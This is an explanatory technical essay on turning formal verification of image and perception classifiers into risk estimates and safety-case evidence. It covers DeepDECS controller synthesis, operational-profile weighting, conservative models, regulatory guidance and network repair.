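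## How do verification results become an estimate of risk?

A counterexample proves that a classifier can fail, but a risk estimate also has to give the frequency of failures in use and the harm they cause. Suppose a car's classifier might read a red traffic light as green. To estimate the risk, an engineer needs to know how often the car meets red lights, how often the classifier misreads them, how many of those errors come out green rather than yellow, and how often such an error ends in a crash. For each kind of mistake, the calculation is

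expected harm = P(true class) × P(wrong label, given the true class) × average harm of that mistake

and the total risk is the sum over all mistakes.

A verifier supplies none of these three factors. It constructs its counterexamples, so they don't show how often similar inputs occur. The violation rate measures a volume of the input space, not how often violations occur in use. The first factor depends on the operational profile, which an engineer estimates from records of real use. The second comes from test images with known labels, and the third from a model of the whole system, including the brakes and the other traffic.

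A verifier can sort real inputs into those where the label provably stays the same under small changes and those where it may change. If the classifier makes most of its errors in the second group, we can trust its labels more in the first.

### Sorting red lights

Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 images of red lights and runs a local robustness check on each. The classifier correctly labels all 700 images that pass the check and misreads 12 of the 300 that fail.

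| Group | Images | Misread | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 700 | 0 | 0% | 0.43% |
| Failed | 300 | 12 | 4% | 6.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.9% |

No errors in 700 images doesn't mean that the true error rate is zero. If the rate were p, the chance of getting 700 independent images right would be (1 − p)⁷⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/700) ≈ 0.43%

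so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. The check is clearly informative here, because if it had nothing to do with errors, the chance that all 12 would land among the 300 failed images would be less than one in a million.

Estimating how often the errors are dangerous requires numbers that did not come from the verifier. Suppose the classifier read 9 of the 12 lights as yellow and 3 as green. If 40 per cent of the lights on the car's routes are red, the classifier reads a red light as green at about 0.12 per cent of all lights. If there is cross traffic in one in ten of those cases, a dangerous error occurs at about 12 in every 100,000 lights.

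The sorting is useful when the car can act on it, for instance by slowing down whenever the check fails. None of the 1,000 images both passed the check and was misread as green, so with 95 per cent confidence this happens at no more than 0.3 per cent of red lights. Without the check, the corresponding bound for misreading red as green is about 0.8 per cent. However, the car will also slow down at green lights that fail the check, and the engineer needs a separate set of green-light images to find out how often.

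### From groups to a controller

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method called DeepDECS, which designs the controller, the software that decides what a system should do with a classifier's output. The first example is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints while another moving agent may cross its path. A small network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether the robot should proceed or wait.

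DeepDECS sorts the test inputs with one or more checks, and Calinescu and colleagues used two. The first passes an input if the network's confidence, after a correction that brings it closer to the actual accuracy, is at least 80 per cent, but this proves nothing about the region around the input. The second checks local robustness within an L2 radius of 0.05 by bounding how fast the network's scores can change. Neither check searches for a counterexample, so an input may fail the robustness check because its label can change within that radius or only because the bound was too loose.

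Each group then gets its own confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each label to inputs of each true class. For the confidence check on 49,000 test inputs, the counts were:

| Check | True situation | Network predicts collision | Network predicts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Collision course | 2,302 | 180 |
| Passed | No collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Failed | Collision course | 2,786 | 353 |
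| Failed | No collision course | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The check is much better at detecting unnecessary warnings than missed collisions. The network gave a false warning for 5 per cent of the harmless inputs that passed and 50 per cent of those that failed. But it missed 7 per cent of the collision courses that passed and 11 per cent of those that failed. A third of the missed collisions were among inputs that passed, which the controller is supposed to trust.

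To use these counts in a model of the robot, DeepDECS calculates, for each true class k, label j and check result v,

P(label j and result v, given class k) = inputs of class k with label j and result v / all inputs of class k

For a missed collision that passes the check, this is 180/5,621, or 3.2 per cent. (A worked example in the paper divides by the 2,482 collision courses that passed. That gives the error rate within the group, but such rates add up to two across both groups, so they can't serve as the probabilities in the model.)

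#### The Markov model

The probabilities go into a Markov chain, a list of the states a system can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. The engineer first writes the chain as if perception were perfect. A software tool then changes it so that the controller receives only the network's label and the check result, while the model still tracks the true situation to count collisions.

In the robot's chain, another agent is nearby 80 per cent of the time, and in a quarter of those cases the robot is on a collision course. If the robot waits, it loses 5 seconds and looks again. Write g₁ for the chance that it proceeds when on a collision course and g₂ for the chance that it proceeds when the other agent is nearby but harmless. From these numbers,

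chance of collision per waypoint = 0.2·g₁ / (0.2 + 0.2·g₁ + 0.6·g₂)

Three possible rules show what the confidence check adds:

| The robot proceeds if | Chance of collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The network predicts no collision | 2.8% | 12.3 s |
| The network predicts no collision and the check passes | 1.2% | 14.0 s |
| The network predicts no collision, but only 17% of the time, at random | 1.2% | 22.6 s |

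Without the check, the robot can match the second rule's safety only by waiting whether or not a prediction is reliable, which takes more than eight seconds longer. All three cases use the same network, so the improvement comes entirely from identifying which of its predictions not to trust.

DeepDECS searches for such rules automatically. For the robot, it varied each probability of waiting in steps of 0.1 and used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in Markov chains, to evaluate every combination. It discarded controllers with less than a 90 per cent chance of a collision-free journey, then kept only those that no other remaining controller beat on both safety and time.

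Using either check brought the best controllers closer to what perfect perception would allow, and using both brought them slightly closer. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) reported in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, an earlier preprint on the method, that the average distance from the perfect-perception results was 0.20 without checks, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the robustness check and 0.11 with both. They also ran the controllers in their simulator, and the measured times and collision rates approached the predictions as journeys grew from 100 to 10,000 waypoints. This supports the mathematics of the model, but it is weaker evidence about a real warehouse because the network's training and test data came from the same simulator.

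### Alerts for distracted drivers

The second application came from SafeSCAD, a project of the University of York, the University of Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University that also included Grese and Pasareanu's analysis of the driver-reaction classifier. SafeSCAD studied cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, heart rate and skin response along with data from the car, and a network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller can then issue any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts.

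The system has to alert drivers often enough to keep them prepared, but not so often that the alerts become a nuisance. Calinescu and colleagues gave every state of the Markov chain a risk score and a nuisance score, and required that over a 45-minute trip the expected total risk stay below 100 and the expected total nuisance below 6,000. These scores have no natural unit, so a total risk of 100 can't be converted into a number of accidents. The system's designers chose the scores, as they would choose the entries of a cost matrix.

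The controllers again offered better combinations of risk and nuisance with one or both checks. In the preprint, the average distance from perfect perception fell from 300 without checks to 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. The confidence check did better than the robustness check here, the reverse of the result for the robot, so an engineer would need to compare them on her own system.

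Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers that assumed the network was always right. For the driver system, none was predicted to meet both limits, and their actual results differed from the predictions. For the robot, the same method produced only two acceptable controllers.

Adding a check provably never makes the best available controller worse, since a controller can always ignore the result. The proof assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. In practice, each extra check can double the number of groups the test inputs are divided into, so each group has fewer inputs and its estimated error rates are less certain.

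The checks must also run while the car is driving. Checking a prediction took 0.2 to 110 milliseconds, fast enough for driver alerts. A complete verifier that needs minutes per image could still sort a test set in the laboratory, but the controller couldn't use its results on the road. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes using checks during development to measure the network's uncertainty, and checks in operation to indicate to the controller how reliable each prediction is. The project also tested a prototype in a driving simulator at the University of Virginia, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report*.

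### Weighting regions by how often they occur

DeepDECS checks each test input but counts an error only if the network gets that input itself wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also count errors on the inputs around it. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (share of use in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell)

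The failure rate is like the violation rate, except that it counts inputs whose predicted label differs from the true label rather than from the network's label at the centre. Suppose 90 per cent of inputs fall in a cell with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 9 per cent in a cell with a rate of 1 per cent, and 1 per cent in a cell with a rate of 50 per cent. Weighting each rate by its cell's share of inputs gives a misclassification probability of 0.68 per cent, most of it from the rarest cell. An unweighted average of the three rates would be 17 per cent.

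Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They made each cell slightly smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so that a single label should be correct throughout the cell. To estimate the share of use in each cell, they replaced each recorded point with a smooth bump and added up the bumps. They estimated each cell's failure rate by running the network on random points from it.

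The unweighted average failure rate was 0.30 per cent. Weighting by the operational profile raised it to 0.49 per cent, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its errors. Dong and colleagues take the low average as a sign of robustness, but the network's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8 per cent. If those points follow the operational profile, the test error and the weighted average estimate the same quantity and should differ only by sampling error.

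One possible cause of the gap is how Dong and colleagues label cells that contain no data. They run the network on random points from the cell and treat its most common answer as the truth. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method records a failure rate of zero. They acknowledge that this labeling would go wrong in regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label those regions.

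The published upper bound is also hard to believe, since it lies only 0.0008 percentage points above the estimate. It assumes that the errors in all the cells' estimates are independent and so largely cancel out. But the bumps were wide enough to spread each data point over dozens of cells in every direction, so neighbouring cells share their errors. (The bound also fits the published "variance" only if that figure is really a standard deviation. Taken literally, the variance would put the bound at 0.88 per cent.)

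#### What a proof adds to a cell

Dong and colleagues measured failure rates by sampling, including Webb and colleagues' multi-level splitting for images, and mention formal verification only as an alternative. If a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label on 80 per cent of a cell's volume, the failure rate in that cell is at most 20 per cent, assuming that inputs are spread evenly within it. (The paper sets the failure rate to the proven share itself, which must be a slip.)

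This works for the square but hardly at all for images. The cells for handwritten digits had a radius of 0.3. A proof at radius 0.15 would cover half the cell's width in each of 784 dimensions, but only one part in 10²³⁶ of its volume, so the upper bound on the failure rate would stay at practically 100 per cent. Sampling gives a much more useful figure for images.

There are also far too many cells to examine. For images, Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, then used those numbers to estimate how common different pictures were. They tested a random selection of balls. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot. On the robot, adversarial training lowered the average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

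A fault tree links misclassification to harm by tracing how component failures combine into an accident. The underwater vehicle might misclassify a pipeline, plan its path wrongly and come too close. If either of two faults is enough to cause the next event, the probability of that event is roughly the sum of the faults' probabilities when both are small. If both faults must happen and they are independent, their probabilities multiply.

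### Replacing single rates with ranges

In the red-light example, an engineer might enter the observed error rate of 0 per cent for the images that passed. Her model would then predict that a car would never misread such a light. But the data are also compatible with the upper bound of 0.43 per cent, at which a car that met 500 of these lights would have an 88 per cent chance of misreading at least one.

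In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues avoid this by giving each probability in the model a range. The software then finds the lowest probability of safety possible within those ranges. They call a model conservative if this lowest probability is no higher than the real system's probability of safety.

Cleaveland and colleagues also widen their ranges to account for detection rates that vary within a state. Suppose a car's detector notices 99 per cent of obstacles at 20 metres and 81 per cent at 40 metres, and a model groups all these distances into one state with an average rate of 90 per cent. If the car has to start braking at 40 metres, the model underestimates the risk, however much data went into the average. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the variation within each state by fitting a curve, and prove that the resulting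 model is conservative with high probability. In tests on automatic braking, including one with an object detector in a driving simulator, their models were conservative, unlike simpler ones.

Averages over different conditions cause the same problem. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied a network that guides aircraft along taxiways. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. With equal numbers of each, a pooled confusion matrix would give an accuracy of about 73 per cent, which is wrong for both conditions. Watson and colleagues build a separate Markov chain for each condition and join the chains in sequence. They also derive limits on the probability of an error. These limits hold for any order of bright and dark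 conditions, as long as somebody has identified the conditions in advance and collected data for each.

### Rare but severe harm

Two classifiers can have the same expected harm but very different risks. Suppose one causes 1 unit of harm on one trip in ten and another causes 100 units on one trip in a thousand. Both average 0.1 units per trip. Conditional value at risk, a common measure of tail risk, averages the harm over a chosen share of trips, those with the most harm. If that share is 1 per cent, the first classifier averages 1 unit and the second averages 10, because a tenth of the second classifier's worst trips cause 100 units each and the rest cause none.

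If the probabilities are known only as ranges, this measure also has a range. If the data allow the second classifier's accident rate to be as high as 0.2 per cent, its average over the worst 1 per cent of trips could be as high as 20 units. This is the worst-case tail risk, the highest value that any probabilities within the ranges would produce. A bound on the probability of breaking a safety rule doesn't provide it, because a scratched bumper and a fatal crash count equally if both break the rule.

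Estimating tail risk takes much more data than estimating an average. Severe accidents depend on rare errors, and a test set with no errors of the relevant kind gives only an upper bound on their rate. Passing a robustness check may justify treating an image as part of a safer group, but 700 images are too few to establish that the group's error rate is as low as one in a million. Establishing that at 95 per cent confidence would take about three million images without an error.

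### When the figures stop applying

All these estimates assume that the test data resemble the inputs in use. In the robot study, only 11.5 per cent of the 49,000 test inputs were collision courses, and 0.7 per cent of the "no collision" predictions that passed the check were wrong. The Markov model assumes that 25 per cent of encounters are collision courses, which raises this error rate to 1.8 per cent. DeepDECS handles this change correctly because it uses error rates within each true class, but it can't correct for collision courses that are harder to recognise in practice than in the test set. The paper also describes the test set as a fifth of 20,000 inputs with equal numbers of each class, which doesn't match the counts it gives.

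The images must also be independent. If the 700 red lights that passed were 35 video frames from each of 20 junctions, and the classifier tended to get all the frames from a junction right or all of them wrong, the engineer would effectively have 20 independent observations. The upper bound would rise from 0.43 per cent to about 14 per cent. A similar problem arises when a system observes the same scene more than once. The robot's model draws a new situation and a new error each time the robot waits, whereas a real network might misread the same stationary obstacle every time.

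Conditions can also change after testing. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) collect new data where the system will operate and calculate the probability that the new error rates still fall within the model's ranges. Suppose the error-rate range for red lights that pass is 0 to 0.43 per cent, and the classifier correctly classifies 200 such lights in a new city. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate falls within the range is only 58 per cent. With one error among the 200, it drops to 21 per cent. Their final guarantee therefore includes both the probability that the model still applies and the probability that the system stays safe if it does.

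A system can also adapt to new conditions. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS by designing a new controller from the error rates of an updated network. This still requires labelled data from the new conditions, and until the new controller is ready, the old one's guarantee may not hold.

An attacker undermines the estimates in a different way, by choosing inputs for their effect rather than at random. A proven robustness check still gives some protection if the attacker can change each red-light image by no more than the radius of the check. When an altered image passes, the classifier gives every image within that radius the same label, including the original. An altered image can therefore pass with a wrong label only if the classifier had already misread the original. In the invented example, that limits the attacker to the 12 misread images,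 or 1.2 per cent of the 1,000. But the attacker might move all 12 into the group that passes, where the engineer had seen no errors. The limit doesn't hold for changes larger than the radius, such as a sticker on the light.

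## What can this evidence support in a decision to deploy a classifier?

Even with a risk estimate, someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier has to argue that the estimate is believable and that the remaining risk is acceptable. In industries such as aviation and rail, engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions.

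### From verdicts to acceptable risk

Suppose an engineer uses a verifier to check, for each of 1,000 images of red traffic lights, whether any change of up to two brightness steps per pixel could make the classifier label the light green. The verifier proves this impossible for 850 images, finds counterexamples for 90 and leaves 60 undecided. To argue from these results that a car may use the classifier, she needs all of the following premises.

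| Premise | Source of support |
|---|---|
| Reading red as green is the mistake that matters most | Analysis of what the car does with each label |
| The 850 proofs hold for the program in the car | The verifier, plus an argument about bugs and rounding |
| Every image shows a red light, and still would after any change within the radius | People who label the images |
| The camera's ordinary noise stays within two brightness steps | Measurements of the camera |
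| The 1,000 images are typical of the red lights the car will meet | Records of real use |
| Errors around the other 150 images are rare enough or harmless enough | Road tests and a model of the traffic |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by whoever is responsible |

The verifier supports only the premise about the 850 proofs, and even that one only in part.

The premise about typical images matters because the car will almost never see an image inside a verified ball, where a proof would apply directly. Two photographs of the same junction, taken a moment apart, usually differ by more than two brightness steps in at least a few pixels. The 850 proofs are therefore evidence about future images only as a sample. If the engineer chose the images at random from real use, she can expect between 83 and 87 per cent of future red lights to pass the same check, though this range is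 a statistical estimate and not itself proved.

In this argument, the 60 undecided balls belong with the 90 violated ones, since she has no proof of robustness for either. Because of the counterexamples, she can't claim in the safety case that small changes never turn red into green.

A verifier cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. NASA (2024) listed the kinds of evidence that are relevant and necessary for machine-learnt aircraft components, but did not establish how much evidence would be sufficient for a given level of criticality.

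### What official documents require

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper uses "stability" for something close to local robustness, meaning that a model handles ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise. It uses "robustness" to mean that a model handles adverse conditions, such as fog or snow, as well as adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the intended domain.

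EASA expects applicants to verify stability across the whole operational design domain (the range of conditions the system is meant for) and to choose perturbations that are representative of it. A radius copied from a research benchmark wouldn't meet that standard without further justification. For robustness, EASA considers formal methods a promising means of compliance but notes that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. It therefore permits formal verification without requiring it. EASA doesn't mention results by class in its objectives on stability and robustness.

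The concept paper also requires a bound on how much worse a model might perform in operation than in development. One of its examples is

gap < √((d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. With n = 60,000, δ = 5 per cent and d = 10,000, which is low for a neural network, the gap could be as large as 64 percentage points. Reducing this limit to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime.

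EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), known as ForMuLA. EASA reports that these methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several certification objectives. The demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for maintenance on the ground. The network outputs a number rather than a class, so its results can't be broken down by class. ForMuLA recommends no particular method or tool, and EASA lists scalability as an unsolved problem.

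Collins also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cofer (2023) listed "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's benefits in a slide presentation. ForMuLA is good evidence that a regulator will consider formal proofs, but much weaker evidence that such proofs would be enough for an image classifier in flight.

Newer aviation rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment. The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) describes as still in development.

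Outside aviation, the most specific document is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, so a company that follows it has a recognised procedure but no automatic permission to deploy. Its published scope doesn't mention results by class.

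The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The Act won't apply directly to the traffic-light classifier because aircraft and cars have their own approval rules, but regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write those rules.

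*Article 9 risk management system* requires measures that leave an acceptable residual risk, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and includes adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Neither article mentions formal verification or results by class, or sets a numerical limit on risk. But if classifying red as green is a hazard, an average over all classes can't show that its residual risk is acceptable. Article 9 therefore gives providers a good reason to report dangerous confusions separately, though it doesn't explicitly require this.

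| Document | Status in December 2026 | Formal verification | Results by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Permitted and encouraged | Not mentioned in the stability and robustness objectives |
| ForMuLA | Research report | Demonstrated, with no tool recommended | Not applicable to its example |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | The subject of the standard | Not mentioned in its scope |
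| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | In force, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Permitted but not mentioned | Not mentioned, but each hazard needs an acceptable residual risk |

### Keeping the system out of a failing region

The simplest response to a failing region is often to restrict the system's use, but this works only if the system or its operator can recognise the region. A collision-avoidance system receives the other aircraft's distance and bearing as numbers, so it could ignore its network within a failing range and use the original table of advisories instead. Nobody can recognise a perturbation ball around a photograph, so the engineer has to look for a condition that the failing images share.

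If 80 of the 90 red lights with counterexamples had the sun behind them, for example, she could have the car hand control to the driver whenever it faces a low sun. She would then need to run the checks on new images taken in the remaining conditions, because she chose the restriction to fit these failures. Expanding the permitted use also requires more evidence. When an approved system moves to another airport, EASA expects the applicant to revisit the stability and robustness objectives.

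### A guard built from verified regions

A runtime guard is a separate program that decides, for each input, whether the system may rely on the network. Grese and Pasareanu suggest one such guard, a safe-region check that stores the centre, radius and label of each verified region and computes the distance from a new input to each centre. If the input falls outside every region, the system does something safer, such as slowing down. They also suggest giving a safety controller a searchable list of the regions as a measure of confidence.

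For the two-input classifier worked by hand above, the largest verified ball around (0.5, 0.5) is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If inputs were spread evenly over the larger box with ε = 0.6, a guard that accepts only this square would reject 30.6 per cent of them, although the label changes for only 2.8 per cent. Ten out of every eleven rejections would be unnecessary. Adding more verified regions along the diagonal would reduce the unnecessary rejections, but each region needs its own proof.

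Such a guard also makes the network redundant for any input the guard accepts. The network assigns the same label throughout a verified region, so the guard could return the stored label without running the network. If that label is wrong for part of the region, the guard will still accept inputs from that part.

This kind of guard is effectively a lookup table with a fallback. It could suit a network with five inputs, but a new photograph would almost never fall inside a stored region, so the car would constantly be slowing down. For images, it is more practical to compute a quick robustness bound for each new input, as DeepDECS does.

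### Repairing the network

The engineer can also change the network to remove the failures. EASA suggests adding adversarial inputs to the training data and retraining. Someone should inspect these inputs first, because training on a false alarm, such as the 0 that came to look like a 6, would train the network to make a mistake.

Retraining doesn't guarantee that the network will get even those inputs right. Counterexample-guided repair is stricter. Boetius, Leue and Sutter, in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe it as a loop:

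1. Search for a counterexample, and stop if a verifier proves that none exists.
2. Add the counterexample to a list.
3. Change the weights so that the network satisfies the property at every input on the list, then return to the search.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Write θ for the weights, J(θ) for the quantity to keep low, such as the error on ordinary data, and f(x, θ) for a number that is negative when the network violates the property at x. The repair then has to

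minimise J(θ) subject to f(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 0 for every counterexample xᵢ on the list

The engineer wants f(x, θ) ≥ 0 for every x in the region, which is infinitely many constraints. The loop adds them one at a time, and the engineer hopes a finite number will be enough.

#### Whether the loop ends

In the two-input classifier, A always scores 1 and B scores the difference between the inputs. Suppose the label should be A throughout the box with ε = 0.6, and that the repair may change only A's score, by as little as possible. The worst counterexample is the corner (1.1, −0.1), where B scores 1.2. Raising A's score to 1.2 gives A the label throughout the box, because B never scores higher than that in the box and ties go to A, so the loop ends after one repair.

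Most verifiers, though, return any counterexample, not necessarily the worst one. Suppose the verifier first returns (1.05, −0.05), where B scores 1.1. The repair raises A's score to 1.1. The verifier then returns an input where B scores 1.15, then one where it scores 1.175, and so on, halving the gap to 1.2 each time. Every repair fixes the counterexample it was given, but with exact arithmetic the loop never ends. Requiring A to win by a small fixed margin would end it in this example.

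Boetius and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. They also showed that it may never end for neural networks with an unbounded input region. They left open the case that matters most in practice, a neural network with a bounded input region. They found no guarantee that the loop ends for any of these models when the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples.

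Their experiments were more encouraging. Verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample usually made the whole repair faster, and the researchers observed no endless runs. Some attacks also sped up repair considerably, although the last step still needs a verifier.

#### Why the repaired network needs new checks

A successful repair proves only the property that the loop checked. Before the repair above, a verifier could have proved that the two-input classifier labels every input within 0.05 of (2.15, 1) as B, because the two input values differ by at least 1.05 throughout that ball. After the repair, the classifier labels the centre of the ball as A, which scores 1.2 to B's 1.15. The old proof is still correct for the original weights, but it doesn't apply to the repaired network. If B was the right label, the repair has created an error far outside the box it was meant to fix.

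The engineer therefore has to repeat every check that the safety case relies on, including checks on classes that the repair wasn't meant to affect. Full retraining calls for even more caution, because networks that differ only in their random seed can vary widely in how many images a verifier can prove robust.

The test data may also need replacing. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent one. An engineer who has repaired a network several times in response to the same 1,000 images of red lights can't use them as an unbiased sample of future ones.

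### Accepting a failing region

Sometimes it is best to leave the failure in place. A repair might lower accuracy on ordinary inputs by enough to outweigh its benefit, or the failure might be harmless in the complete system. For example, the collision-avoidance networks gave wrong advisories, but under the stated assumptions these could never lead to a near collision.

The safety case should then record the region, the wrong labels that are possible there, the reason for accepting them and the conditions under which that reason holds. If the reason is that the car always brakes gently for a yellow light, the engineer should revisit the decision when the braking software changes. Undecided regions are harder to accept on such grounds, because she doesn't know which wrong labels are possible. She can accept one if every wrong label would be harmless, or if the system has a fallback that doesn't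 depend on the classifier.

She might also argue that the car will never meet the counterexample on the road. This is probably true of most individual counterexamples, but the same argument could be made about any of them, so accepting it as sufficient would leave little point in running the checks.

### Small perturbations and unfamiliar conditions

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard image in which changing one pixel makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They concede that this example is arguably artificial. They also show a traffic sign on which somebody had modified the digit 3, noting that some modern cars have misread signs, and an unusual real sign from Alaska.

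Sceptics can argue that real failures look much more like the two signs than the single pixel. Fog, snow or an unfamiliar design can change thousands of pixels by far more than two brightness steps. A proof about tiny changes therefore gives hardly any reason to expect correct labels in those conditions.

A verifier also cannot cover bad weather simply by using a larger radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. The balls of radius 0.5 around an image of a red light and an image of a green light therefore both contain the grey image. A classifier can give the grey image only one label, so no classifier that labels both lights correctly can be robust around both at that radius.

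Small perturbations are still worth checking because every camera produces some noise, and an attacker may look for inputs that would never arise by chance. The DeepDECS results suggest that fragile inputs can also be a sign of ordinary errors, although those results don't cover unfamiliar conditions. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety-critical and security-critical settings, where the heavy computation it requires is easier to justify.

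Verification also doesn't have to use balls. An engineer could model haze by blending an image x₀ with plain white:

image(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·white, for t from 0 to 0.4

The verifier then searches over one number, t, instead of thousands of pixels. A counterexample would be a density of haze at which the classifier fails, which is much easier to interpret and to reproduce on a test track. Real fog gets thicker with distance, so a proof for this simple model wouldn't cover all fog, or any other condition the engineer hadn't thought to model.

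EASA seems right to ask for evidence about ordinary fluctuations and separate tests for fog, snow and inputs from outside the intended domain. To help decide how much effort each deserves, a manufacturer could collect the errors its cars make on the road, find the most similar images in its test set and compare their critical radii with those of other test images. Unusually small radii would mean that robustness checks give some warning of failures in unfamiliar conditions. Otherwise, the manufacturer would probably learn more from another winter of test drives.
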